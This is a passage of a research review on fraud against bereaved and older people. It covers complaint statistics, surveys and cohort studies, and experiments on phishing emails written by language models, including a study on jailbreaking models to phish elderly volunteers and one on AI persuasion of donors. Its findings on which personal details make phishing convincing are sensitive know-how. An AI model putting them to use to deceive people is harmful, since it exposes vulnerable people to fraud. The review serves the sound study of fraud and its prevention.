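The label means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. It therefore covers victims who suspected a chatbot but were talking to a person, and presumably also people who invested in a bogus AI company. Bogus AI companies could greatly affect the total, because investment fraud makes up $632 million of the $893 million. The label also misses victims who never realised that a machine had written to them, and the FBI thinks many victims are unaware of how far AI is involved.

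The types of fraud most closely related to bereavement account for little of this money. Losses in romance and confidence fraud complaints that mentioned AI came to $19 million, about 2% of all reported losses to that type of fraud. Losses in government impersonation complaints that mentioned AI came to $7 million.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimates losses of $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud and $148 billion to all scams, after adjusting for unreported crime. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. Using the same multiplier for both assumes that victims of AI-enabled fraud are as likely to report it as other scam victims, and that they know AI was involved. The second assumption is doubtful, so the $6.3 billion estimate could be much too high or much too low.

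### Who loses money, and how much

Younger adults were more likely than people over 60 to report losing money to fraud in 2024, but the typical loss grew with age, according to FTC data presented to a forum on adult protection (Fletcher, 2025, *FTC Data Insights*). Younger adults were much more likely to report losses to online shopping, investment and job scams.

According to the bank Synovus, 44% of the people in their twenties who reported to the FTC that year had lost money. Their median loss was about $417, compared with $1,000 for people in their seventies and $497 for all ages, according to AARP. *Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025* gives a 2025 median of $305 for people in their twenties.

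Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* charts FTC data for Illinois in 2025. Among people who filed a report, 41.5% of those aged 19 and under had lost money, compared with 16% of those aged 80 and over. The median loss was $129 for the younger group and $1,500 for the older group. Illinois may not be typical of the country, but the pattern matches Fletcher's.

These percentages describe only people who contacted the authorities. An 85-year-old who hangs up on a false funeral director and reports the call lowers the loss rate for her age group, while a 19-year-old who deletes a suspicious text probably tells nobody. Older people may be better at spotting fraud, or just more willing to report a near miss.

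The typical loss is higher for older people partly because they have more money to lose. But the FTC's age tables group widows with married people of the same age, so they can't show whether losing a husband makes a woman more likely to pay a scammer.

### Why the totals can't isolate life-event fraud

The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, and none of the types refers to a recent death, birth or wedding, so bereavement fraud is spread across several categories. The call to Donna Herndon would count as government impersonation. A widow who sent money to a romance scammer would appear under "Confidence/Romance", along with grandparents who paid to rescue a grandchild from a fake emergency. The $7,000 case might count as extortion if the callers threatened to expose the husband's supposed tax affairs. Fraud by someone posing as a funeral director could be counted as phishing or "Other".

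Only one complaint type, "Lottery/Sweepstakes/Inheritance", has a name that suggests a death. It covers people who are invited to collect an inheritance from an unknown relative, and they need not have lost anyone.

The AI label shows that the FBI can count something across crime types. A similar label for a recent death would be useful, although some cases would be hard to classify. Christine "Kitty" Hansen, an 81-year-old in North Dakota, lost $100,000 to callers who said she had won a sweepstakes and owed tax on the prize. According to OverSixty's *Phone scammers steal $100,000 from widow two days after husband's death*, she said they had "caught her at a bad time", but their story had nothing to do with her husband. Her case would count if the label covered every complaint from a recently bereaved person. If it covered only frauds that exploit a death, her case would count only if the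 callers knew her husband had died.

In 2025, 6,769 older people reported to the FTC that they had lost $100,000 or more. They were only 6% of the older people who reported losing money, but their losses, which averaged about $310,000, made up 70% of the total. Most reported losses were under $1,000, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026).

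Funeral-home fraud is too small to noticeably change the $3 billion total. If 15,000 more families each lost $2,000 to an impostor and all of them reported it, the total would rise by 1%. The number of people reporting six-figure losses grew nearly sixfold between 2020 and 2025. A change of a few hundred in the number of investment frauds could hide a large rise or fall in bereavement fraud.

Most losses are never reported to either agency. The FTC's range for 2025 implies that older people reported between a fortieth and a quarter of the money they lost. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) quotes the agency's caution that underreporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood". The upper estimate rose by 47% in a year, but the range is so wide that actual losses could have risen much less.

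Bereaved people may not report fraud at the same rate as others. Hansen said she felt foolish, and a widow who believes that her husband broke the law has his supposed crime to hide as well as her embarrassment. Someone arranging a funeral may not have an hour to fill in a federal complaint form. Those who avoid the loss often have no need to file a complaint, because the funeral home can tell them over the phone that the bill is settled.

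## Surveys and cohort studies of who is defrauded after a life event

Most people who lose money to fraud never file a complaint, but some will tell an interviewer, so surveys are better than complaint files for finding out whether bereavement raises the risk. Some researchers ask thousands of people once about both fraud and recent misfortunes. Others question the same people every year, so they can see which came first. The one-off surveys show a large difference in fraud between people with and without a recent misfortune, but the main cohort study found none.

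### One-off surveys

In the winter of 2011–12, the FTC surveyed 3,638 American adults by calling random landline and mobile numbers. *Consumer Fraud in the United States, 2011* (Anderson, 2013) found that 15.8% of those who had been through a "serious negative life event" in the previous two years had been victims of fraud during 2011, compared with 6.1% of the rest. The gap is too wide to be explained by sampling error. People in trouble may also be deeper in debt or more willing to take risks, so Anderson controlled for these traits and for age, income, education, patience and skill with numbers. This reduced the gap only from 9.7 percentage points to 8.3.

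The survey's main weakness is that a single question covered divorce, job loss, a serious illness or injury in the family, and the death of a relative or close friend, without asking which had happened. Almost half the sample (49.1%) said yes, a share Anderson found "surprisingly high". Bereaved people may account for most of the gap, but it is equally possible that people who had lost their jobs account for it and that the bereaved ran no extra risk.

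The kinds of fraud give some support to the second reading. The widest relative gap was in frauds that exploit debt, such as false offers to repair someone's credit or reduce a mortgage: 3.0% of people with a recent event had fallen for one, against 0.8% of the others. People with a recent event were also three times as likely to have more debt than they could handle. Someone who has lost a job and is looking for a loan meets more bogus lenders. But people with a recent event were defrauded more often in every group of frauds in the survey, including weight-loss products, where debt is an unlikely cause.

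The survey also did not cover impostor scams or romance fraud, the frauds that most concern the bereaved. Its 17 categories included miracle diets, unwanted club memberships, pyramid schemes and counterfeit cheques. Anderson's result is therefore evidence that people with recent misfortunes fall for ordinary consumer fraud more often, but it provides little evidence on whether a new widow is more likely to pay a false funeral bill.

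The order of events is uncertain too. The survey asked about misfortunes in the past two years but fraud in the past year, so a man who was defrauded in February and lost his father in October would count as a victim with a life event. Only 14% of the people the interviewers tried to reach took part. If people with troubles to talk about were more willing to participate, the survey would overstate the connection between misfortune and fraud.

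The FTC found the same link when it repeated the survey in 2017. A Chinese study, *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud*, also found that negative life events predicted victimization, which it explains mostly by greater exposure to fraud. People who have divorced or lost a job may go out less and spend more time online, and they are more likely to be looking for friends, work or a loan. If so, misfortune exposes people to more fraudsters and may not impair their judgement.

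AARP's 2021 survey screened more than 9,000 adults for losses to 26 common scams, then questioned 3,280 of them at length (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022, *A Moment's Notice*). The 1,085 who had lost money reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 among the 2,195 who had not. These events included a death in the family, a job loss and loneliness, according to AARP's *Stress Plays Key Role in Fraud Susceptibility*, so the averages combine bereavement with other troubles. Because the survey compares victims with non-victims, it can't show what share of bereaved people lose money.

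The victims in that survey also recalled encountering more scams in the previous year, about 11 of the 26 compared with about seven for the others. Victims may really be more exposed to scams and have more troubled lives. But someone who has lost $2,000 also has a reason to search the past year for an explanation, and will probably remember more suspicious calls and difficult weeks than someone who lost nothing, which good interviewing can't fully correct for.

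Some of the troubles on AARP's list, such as loneliness, may also be results of the fraud. The review *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* describes victims who withdraw from other people, blame themselves and lose trust. A survey that measures loneliness after the loss can't show whether the victim was lonely before the fraud or became lonely because of it.

AARP attributes the gap to stress using up people's mental capacity, much as the Federal Reserve's advice to banks does, but the survey didn't test this. AARP also quotes a man convicted of investment fraud, who asked targets for their life story until he found a painful subject and then kept returning to it. His victims told him about the illness or death themselves, so he didn't need an obituary.

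### A cohort questioned every year

*Contextual and Social Predictors of Scam Susceptibility and Fraud Victimization* (Sur, DeLiema and Brown, 2021) uses data from the Rush Memory and Aging Project, which recruits older people around Chicago. Because the project examines them every year, it could establish the order of events. The paper covers 1,272 participants aged 65 and over, none with known dementia when they joined. Each year the participants reported negative life events, answered questions about loneliness, well-being and social support, and said whether they had been a victim of fraud in the past year. They also rated themselves on five statements about how they deal with strangers who want to sell them something.

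Of the participants, 24.5% reported fraud at least once, and 8.8% did so in an average year. Those who had experienced negative events were no more likely to report fraud afterwards. Their scam susceptibility, the score from the five statements, was higher by 0.016 points per event on a scale from 1 to 7. This small difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for social circumstances and cognition.

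The cohort was large enough to reveal a gap like the one in the FTC's survey even in one round of interviews, and Sur and her colleagues had several. If half the participants had been through an event in a given year, and this made them 2.6 times as likely to report fraud, then at the cohort's average rate about 81 of them would have reported fraud that year, against 31 of the others. The study could still have missed a modest effect, or one limited to a single kind of event.

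The designs may disagree partly because the one-off surveys exaggerate. As already noted, respondents have to recall past events, the order of those events is uncertain, and some of the troubles they report result from the fraud. Yearly interviews reduce all three problems.

Few people over 65 lose a job or go through a divorce, so the "negative events" in the Rush cohort must have been mainly illness and death. If job loss and debt produced most of the gap in the FTC's survey, a cohort of retired people would show little of it. That would weaken the theory that grief itself makes people easy to defraud.

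The two studies also asked about fraud differently. The FTC asked about particular experiences without using the word "fraud" and decided afterwards which ones qualified. It did this because of a test in its first survey, in 2003, in which many people who described one of the listed frauds had said no to a general question about being a victim, and many who said yes described something else. Sur and colleagues asked only a yes-or-no question. The choice of definition can greatly change the results. For 2017, the FTC's method gave a victimization rate of 15.9%, according to ICPEN's *FTC Releases Results of 2017 Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Survey*. A Justice Department survey of seven types of financial fraud gave 1.25% for the same year, according to Morgan's *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (2021).

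A general question also picks up frauds in which the victim's state of mind plays no part. In England and Wales the ONS, the national statistics office, found that victims had no contact with the offender in 79% of fraud incidents in the year to March 2025. For bank and credit account fraud the share was 90%. A thief can use a stolen card number whether or not its owner is grieving. If many of the Rush participants who said yes were thinking of an unfamiliar charge on a bank statement, their answers would make it harder to detect any effect of bereavement on frauds that depend on persuasion.

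Cohort studies that interview people once a year can miss frauds that happen soon after a life event. If Lisa Ann Motto had been in such a study and had paid the man who called the day after her husband's obituary appeared, she would have reported the death and the fraud at the same interview. If the study looked only for fraud reported at a later interview than the death, it might well have missed her case.

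The adjusted result for susceptibility has a subtler problem. If a husband's death makes a woman lonely, and loneliness makes her readier to talk to a stranger on the phone, then a model that holds loneliness constant removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. This changes little here because the effect was tiny before any adjustment.

On balance, the cohort study is better evidence than the one-off surveys on whether misfortune in general makes older people more likely to be victims of fraud in general, and it found no such effect. It does not rule out an effect on the narrow set of frauds that exploit a death. The FTC's ratio of 2.6 is best treated as a generous estimate of the advantage an offender gains from a life event. It also combines how often fraudsters reach people with how often those people then pay.

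### Susceptibility and victimization

Many studies of older people measure only susceptibility to scams, which is easy to confuse with fraud victimization. Susceptibility is a questionnaire score of how readily someone would engage with a scam. Victimization means that a fraudster reached the person and succeeded, and surveys record it only if the person noticed the fraud, remembered it and was willing to disclose it. A trusting man whom no fraudster ever calls can therefore score high on susceptibility without being a victim.

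The two measures gave different results in the Rush cohort. Lonely people and people with poor well-being scored higher on susceptibility, but people with more social support reported more fraud, which surprised the researchers. Sociable people may be more exposed to fraud because they answer the phone and belong to groups. Their friends and family may also help them recognise that they were defrauded. Someone who describes an odd investment to a daughter may learn that it was a fraud, while a person with nobody to tell may go on believing in it and report no fraud.

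People who have certainly paid fraudsters often don't disclose it. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* surveyed households whose payments to mail fraudsters US postal inspectors had intercepted. Of the 934 that responded, 34.6% reported none of five types of fraud in the past year. Some had presumably paid before that year began, and the letters were addressed to the household, so another member may have replied. Still, the figure is a reason for caution about any study that relies on self-reports.

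Researchers can avoid relying on people's memories by staging a scam. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, they contacted older people in the name of an invented government agency about a supposed breach of their retirement benefits. Most (68.5%) didn't engage, and 15.1% engaged but seemed wary and gave no information. The remaining 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of those provided personal information. About one person in eight therefore did so, well above the share of Rush participants who report fraud in a year. However, everyone in the experiment was targeted, which isn't true in ordinary life.

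*Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a questionnaire could predict fraud among participants in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50. In 2018, 304 people completed a six-item scale of how financially vulnerable they felt, and in 2022 they answered a question about fraud. Of the third who felt most vulnerable, 12.5% later reported fraud, compared with 1.9% of the third who felt least vulnerable. Age, sex, education and income did not predict fraud. But the result is based on only 19 victims, and seven in eight people in the high-risk group reported no fraud, so a bank that treated everyone with a high score as a likely victim would be wrong about most of them.

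### Widowhood on its own

A study of widowhood alone would compare people whose husband or wife had recently died with similar people whose spouse was still living, and count frauds in both groups. None of the large surveys has published that comparison. They put widowed people into broader categories:

| Study | Where widowed people are counted | What the study found about that group |
|---|---|---|
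| Anderson, United States, 2011 | Single | 11.4% were victims, against 10.2% of married people; the difference is within sampling error |
| DeLiema and colleagues, Americans over 50 | With single, divorced and separated people | Not among the traits that went with more fraud |
| ONS, England and Wales, 2024–25 | With separated and divorced people | 17% more likely to be victims than married people |
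| Hall and colleagues, Michigan researchers | Unmarried | More common among people seeking help after exploitation |

*Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization* (DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues, 2018) is the second of these, and used data on 11,461 people from the Health and Retirement Study. The South West Londoner reported the ONS figure and added that single people were less likely than married people to be victims. If so, living without a spouse can't be the whole explanation, and having lost one, through death or separation, may matter. But divorced people could account for the entire 17%, and four-fifths of the incidents involved no contact with an offender.

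*Financial Stressors and Resources Associated With Financial Exploitation* (Hall, Moray and colleagues, 2022) compared 62 older adults who had sought help after financial exploitation with 80 who had no such history. Those who had sought help were more often unmarried. However, financial exploitation includes theft by relatives as well as fraud by strangers, and people without a spouse may need more outside help to deal with the damage.

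These categories are broad partly because the numbers are small. If one adult in a hundred had lost a husband or wife in the two years before the FTC's interviews, the sample would have included about 36 of them. Two of the 36 would be victims at the rate for people without a life event, and about six at the rate for people with one. A difference of four people is too small to support a finding.

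An older cohort would do better. If 3% of the Rush participants lost a spouse each year, seven years would produce roughly 270 bereavements. If bereavement had no effect on fraud, there would be about 23 reports of fraud in the year around the death, and a doubling to 47 would be detectable. The Health and Retirement Study is larger still, and it records family structure and the year in which victims say the fraud took place. A researcher could compare that year with the year of the spouse's death, so the data needed to answer the question probably already exist.

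For now, the best evidence that widowhood matters comes from offenders' choices. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* cites an experiment in which researchers used automated messages to string fraudsters along while posing as invented people. The fraudsters preferred to engage with an older widow over younger characters, but it isn't clear whether her age or her widowhood attracted them. A romance fraudster quoted by AARP said the dating sites he used were full of lonely people who had recently lost someone. Both accounts suggest that some offenders think bereaved people are worth their time, but the offenders could be wrong, and neither account shows whether bereaved people pay more often.

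### Loneliness, depression and cognition

Bereavement could indirectly raise the risk of being defrauded by making people lonely or depressed. The evidence linking loneliness or depression to fraud is stronger than the evidence that bereavement leads to fraud in this way.

In the survey of households that had paid mail fraudsters, lonelier people and people with little or no emergency money reported more frequent victimization. Seeing friends and family more often made no difference, and neither did living with someone. The finding about living with someone fits poorly with routine activity theory, which would count a companion in the house as a guardian. It also conflicts with a survey of more than 1,000 people who had reported scams to the Better Business Bureau. Those who lived alone were more likely to lose money, according to NKyTribune's *New research shows how scammers victimize consumers*.

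The two results may be compatible. The Better Business Bureau survey compared people who paid with people who didn't, and a companion at home may well stop a first payment. The postal survey covered households where somebody had already paid, often many times, so any companion there had already failed to prevent a payment. People can also feel lonely without being alone. A widow whose children ring every day may still miss talking to her husband.

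Sur and colleagues used the Rush data to simulate how average susceptibility would change if every participant had the lowest possible loneliness score for seven years. It fell by 6.3%. Holding well-being at its maximum cut it by 11.2%, and doing both cut it by 16.7%, which is less than half a point on the seven-point scale. No befriending scheme could achieve these changes for everybody. The reductions were larger among people who were single, divorced or widowed, so loneliness and low well-being seem to matter more for people without a partner. These results concern only susceptibility, but reported victimization rose when the researchers simulated consistently high social support.

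DeLiema and colleagues took each person's health, wealth and mood from a survey six years before a questionnaire about fraud in the previous five years, so these measurements came before any fraud reported. People who were more depressed in the earlier survey reported more fraud. Fraud had no measurable effect on their later psychological health, though it was associated with lower savings. In other surveys, many victims describe severe distress. The findings may differ because the distress had faded by the next interview or because most of the losses were small.

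But a depression score from 2002 can't reflect a husband's death in 2006, so this study also doesn't measure the grief that followed. No single trait reliably predicted fraud in all three waves of the study, so the traits are a weak basis for picking out individuals.

Studies of susceptibility mostly agree that weaker cognition goes with greater vulnerability. In the staged government scam, weaker cognition, lower financial literacy and less awareness of scams were associated with greater vulnerability. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* links phishing vulnerability to lower cognition and to a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Yang, Hackett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation*, found more exploitation among people with cognitive decline and poor physical health in surveys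 of 1,918 people. Risk was greatest among people with both low socioeconomic status and difficulty managing their emotions. They ran three separate surveys because earlier findings on age, trust and social support had contradicted one another.

These studies measured slow cognitive decline, not the confusion of the first weeks after a death. They do suggest that losing a guardian would matter most to people whose cognition had already declined. A wife may have checked her husband's bills for years, and when she dies nobody compensates for his decline. A survey could test this by comparing widowed and married people at the same level of cognition.

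Earlier victimization is a better-documented warning sign than any recent event. Hu, Andrade and Chen (2025), in *Who's at Risk and Why?*, analysed 8,151 Chinese adults aged 57 and over and found that those who had experienced fraud before were exposed to it more, fell victim more often and lost more money. The 16,903 usable addresses initially on the American postal inspectors' list belonged to only 2,857 households. Bereaved parents who have paid a fraudster before need more attention than those who haven't.

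### Age, and the rise since 2008

Older people typically lose larger sums when defrauded, but both surveys and the FTC's complaint data generally show that they are defrauded less often than younger adults. In the FTC's 2011 survey, the rate peaked at 14.3% among people aged 45 to 54 and was less than half that among those 75 and over. In its 2017 survey, the rate was highest, at 22%, among people aged 35 to 44. *Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society*, which uses a European survey of nearly 27,000 people, reports a rate of 46.7% for those over 65 and 61.8% for those aged 35 to 49. The gap was wider for online fraud, at 17.7% and 40.3%.

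Much of this is a matter of opportunity. Someone who is retired, owns a house and shops in person has little use for a false job offer or a bogus loan. Anderson's figures by type of fraud show how strongly the risk follows what people need at each stage of life:

| Type of fraud (share of age group, 2011) | 18–24 | 35–44 | 65–74 | 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fraud in the survey | 11.7% | 12.1% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
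| Work and business schemes | 4.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Debt and loan offers | 1.0% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| False prizes | 1.3% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

False prizes were the exception, with the highest rate among people aged 65 to 74. More than half of those 75 and over described themselves as unwilling to take risks, compared with 17% of the youngest group. When Anderson controlled for such traits, most differences by age were no longer statistically significant, so age itself may protect people less than the traits that come with it.

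Surveys also miss some of the most vulnerable old people. The Health and Retirement Study doesn't give its fraud questionnaire to relatives who answer for someone too impaired to be interviewed, and it leaves out people living in institutions. The Rush study began with people free of known dementia. A widower whose memory is failing and who has sent cheques to false charities is unlikely to appear in any of these figures. Laboratory studies err in the other direction, because they test how well people of different ages spot a liar but not how often they meet one.

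The share of older Americans who report fraud has nonetheless been rising. Leguizamon and colleagues found that 5.0% of respondents to the Health and Retirement Study (347 of 6,920) said in 2008 that they had been victims of fraud in the past five years. By 2022 the share was 10.2% (448 of 4,380). The paper's odds ratios imply about 6% in both 2010 and 2012, and about 8% in 2020.

Almost all of this rise came before chatbots could have contributed to it. The people questioned in 2022 were reporting fraud from as far back as 2017, and ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. Cheap internet calls, online payments and the isolation of the pandemic are likelier causes, though the study doesn't test any of them. Because reported fraud among older people was already doubling without language models, a higher figure in the next wave would be evidence that they had made things worse only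 if it exceeded the existing trend. That trend added about two percentage points between 2020 and 2022.

The trend has its own weaknesses. The question doesn't define fraud, so some people may have counted failed attempts, and wider publicity about scams could lead more of them to do so. Fewer people answered in 2022 than in 2008, and about a third took part in more than one wave. People also seem to be poor at remembering fraud over several years. Parti cites a meta-analysis of 12 studies in which about 5.4% of older adults reported fraud when asked about the past year, and 5.6% when asked about periods of up to five years. If people remembered reliably, far more should have reported fraud over the longer periods.

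## Experiments on phishing written by language models

Experiments, unlike surveys, can show whether a message written by a language model would fool someone who ignores an ordinary one. Experimenters send different messages to similar people and count who opens the link. In these experiments, tailoring an email to its recipient consistently raises the click rate, but results differ on whether language models tailor emails as well as skilled humans do.

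### A field trial with 7,741 university employees

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized phishing on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The trial was part of the university's regular phishing training, so anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise.

The researchers' software found public web pages about 4,010 of the employees and nothing about the other 3,731. Of the 4,010, 3,310 received an email that a language model had tailored to them, usually an academic invitation or similar. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote individual emails to another 100, chosen at random, and spent seven minutes on each. The remaining 600 and everyone without public information received one of two generic emails, either a password-reset notice that people had written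 for earlier training or an invitation to a staff survey that a language model had written.

The table gives clicks as a share of the emails that reached a mailbox.

| Email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | With public information | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a human | With public information | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | With public information | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
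| Generic, written by humans | With public information | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, written by AI | Without public information | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| Generic, written by humans | Without public information | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

The published click rates are 10.0% for AI-personalized emails, 24.2% for human-personalized ones, 3.7% for all generic AI emails and 4.1% for all generic human ones. The 10.0% is slightly too low because the researchers divided clicks by emails sent, whereas for the other three rates they divided by emails delivered.

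Czybik and colleagues write in their abstract that AI personalization "almost triples" the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin research institute where two of them work, puts the increase at 2.4 times. Both figures are consistent with the 10.0% click rate for AI-personalized emails, which is 2.7 times the 3.7% for generic AI emails and 2.4 times the 4.1% for generic human emails. The paper also uses 2.4 for a different comparison, the advantage of human-personalized emails over AI-personalized ones.

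Both figures probably exaggerate the effect of personalization, because most people who received a generic email had no public web presence. Whichever generic email they received, these people clicked less often than people with a web presence. More of their addresses were also dead, so some of the working ones may have belonged to people who rarely read their email. Among employees with a web presence, 32 of 547 (5.9%) clicked on a generic email. Compared with that group, AI personalization multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. Because the comparison group had so few clicks, the true factor could be from about 1.3 to 2.5.

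More public information about a person didn't make the emails more effective. People with short profiles clicked 12.7% of the time, those with medium-length profiles 12.1%, and those with the longest profiles 6.3%. Czybik and colleagues compared the wording of profiles and emails and concluded that the models reused the few facts in a short profile almost directly, but paraphrased a long one until the personal details faded. Alternatively, people with long profiles may be senior academics who are tired of conference invitations. But they clicked on the generic emails about as often as everyone else (5.5%, against 6.0%), so they don't seem to be more cautious in general.

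Some conditions of the trial probably lowered the click rates and others raised them. A week before the first email, the university told all employees that a phishing exercise was coming and sent them training material. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and stronger ones were already available. BIFOLD therefore argues that the true effect is larger. That is plausible for the click rate, but a warning also discourages people from clicking on generic emails, so the ratio between the two click rates need not be larger. On the other hand, the university exempted the emails from its spam filter, which real offenders can't count on.

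### Language models against skilled humans

The human-personalized emails got more than twice as many clicks per message as the AI ones. Even allowing for chance in a group of 99, the click rate for the human-personalized emails was probably at least 17%.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found no such gap in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the 2026 journal version of their paper on a 2024 experiment with 101 volunteers. They recruited people through university mailing lists and flyers on and around campuses, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails and did not mention phishing.

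| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Control: an ordinary spam email, lightly edited | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, then checked by humans | 56% |

Each group had about 25 people, so the equal click rates are weak evidence that the AI and expert emails were equally good. The true rate for either could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. A formatting fault also expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). Without the fault, the expert emails might have done worse than the AI emails, although 13 people are too few to tell.

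The human writers in the two studies also had different tasks. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, experts wrote one email for all recipients, about a research project broad enough to interest people in many fields. The test on 101 volunteers therefore compared AI emails based on research into each recipient with a good generic email. In the Braunschweig study by Czybik and colleagues, the human author also researched each recipient, and the human's tailored emails did better than the AI's.

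The AI in the American study also had advantages. Heiding and colleagues used the leading commercial models of 2024, and each volunteer had stated their university and field when signing up, which made it easier to find the right person. The German system started with only an email address. The American profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. The American volunteers were also expecting marketing emails and so had little reason to fear a link, which helps to explain why all the personalized emails did better in that study.

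Earlier experiments suggest that models were catching up with humans at writing phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues cite a trial by Heiding's group with 112 participants, in which emails by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44% and emails by skilled humans up to 79%. They also cite *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), which tested emails that appeared to come from inside a large university on roughly 9,000 employees over 11 months. The AI-written emails did about as well as the human-written ones, but neither kind was tailored to individuals.

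None of these experiments compares a leading model with an expert who has researched each recipient. In the Braunschweig experiment, the small models were clearly worse than a skilled person. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, and may have closed it. But an offender doesn't need the best possible email if a cheaper one can go to far more people. The human author in Braunschweig needed nearly 12 hours for 100 emails.

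### Older volunteers

University staff and students are younger than most widowed people. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails, 268 in all, and 12 people clicked.

In the trial, 11% of the older volunteers clicked, but only 4.5% of the emails led to a click. Reuters, whose reporters helped run the trial, cites a figure from the cybersecurity firm Proofpoint that 5.8% of millions of simulated scam emails deceived the employees who received them. That figure counts emails, so the comparable result is the 4.5%. The volunteers therefore clicked slightly less often per message than ordinary employees, although they received different emails in different conditions.

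The trial had no group that received human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made the messages more persuasive. The reporters also chose the nine emails from several dozen because they seemed the most likely to deceive, which may have raised the click rate. But the volunteers may have clicked less because they had agreed to take part in a study about emails and received several messages within a few days. Members of a computer club may also know more about online fraud than most people their age. Only 12 people clicked, so the true share of similar volunteers who would click could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

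The 12 had only opened a link, though Heiding and Lermen describe them as "successfully compromised". One was Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, who clicked on an offer of discounts for older people and couldn't explain why. "I don't really need a discount," he told Reuters. The previous Christmas he had given his card details in response to a real fraudulent email about delivery fees, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

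### Which details people believe

In other experiments, participants know the phishing emails are fake, which lets researchers vary the details more finely. For *Engineered Persuasion*, 180 American workers gave their name, employer, job and duties, a coworker's first name and a project they shared with that coworker. A language model then wrote up to eight simulated phishing emails for each person, some using more of this information than others. The participants rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

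Participants chose to open the link 31.9% of the time when an email mentioned only their workplace, and 43.0% of the time when it also drew on their job, duties, coworker and project. At the two intermediate levels of detail, the rate was about 36%, which was not clearly different from the rate for workplace-only emails. Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose only from 57 to 64 out of 100.

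Among people who did not open the link, the extra detail also lowered the share who would report the email as phishing from 37% to 28%, while more said they would simply delete it. If the same happens outside a survey, well-tailored frauds would leave fewer traces in official statistics than clumsy ones, even when they fail.

The participants' explanations show why accuracy matters. One was suspicious of an email about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any. Another noticed a reference to an events team that their employer didn't have. Participants also distrusted requests to confirm a password or send documents, and emails about matters a colleague would normally raise by phone or in person. Training can build on these habits, which don't require anyone to recognize that a machine wrote the email.

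*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a similar result. One group of participants rated real phishing emails, and another rated AI-written ones based on public social media posts. The AI-written emails were rated more realistic. Of the 10 AI emails that participants found most suspicious, seven had weak personalization, compared with two of the 10 least suspicious. The ratings cover only 35 AI emails, and the weakly personalized ones may also have been worse in other ways.

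These opinions all come from people who knew they were judging emails in a study. Someone clearing a full inbox pays less attention than a paid survey participant, so they might miss an error the participant would catch, but they might also delete the email without reading it.

### From clicks to payments

Opening a link usually costs the recipient nothing. A fraudster makes money only if the person then hands over details or sends a payment, and the payment goes through. None of the phishing experiments measured those later steps, which Heiding and colleagues named as a subject for future research.

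Clicks on different emails also differ in how likely they are to lead to a stolen password. Someone who follows a password-reset link is probably about to type a password, while someone who follows a link to a conference programme may only be curious. In Braunschweig the AI-personalized emails were mostly invitations, and the generic email written by humans was a password reset. The few people who answered questions after clicking on the AI-personalized emails gave curiosity as their main reason. So the AI-personalized emails could have got more than twice as many clicks as the generic ones but had a smaller advantage in stolen passwords.

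In the staged government-agency scam described earlier, the researchers went further and recorded who gave personal information, but they did not set out to compare a language model with a human.

The best experimental evidence that language models can persuade people to give money comes from a study of charitable donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant had a text conversation, typically lasting about 10 minutes, without being told whether the other party was human, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

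Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral subject, those who talked to the canvassers gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The experiment had 2,888 participants, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

Donating is much closer to payment than clicking is, but it still differs greatly from being defrauded. The charity was real, so the participants were right to trust it, and they were giving away a small sum they had just received. A widow who pays a false funeral bill sends thousands of dollars of her own, and her bank may stop the transfer. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. That limits what a charity can gain from one conversation, but would matter little to an impostor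 who wants the money the same day.

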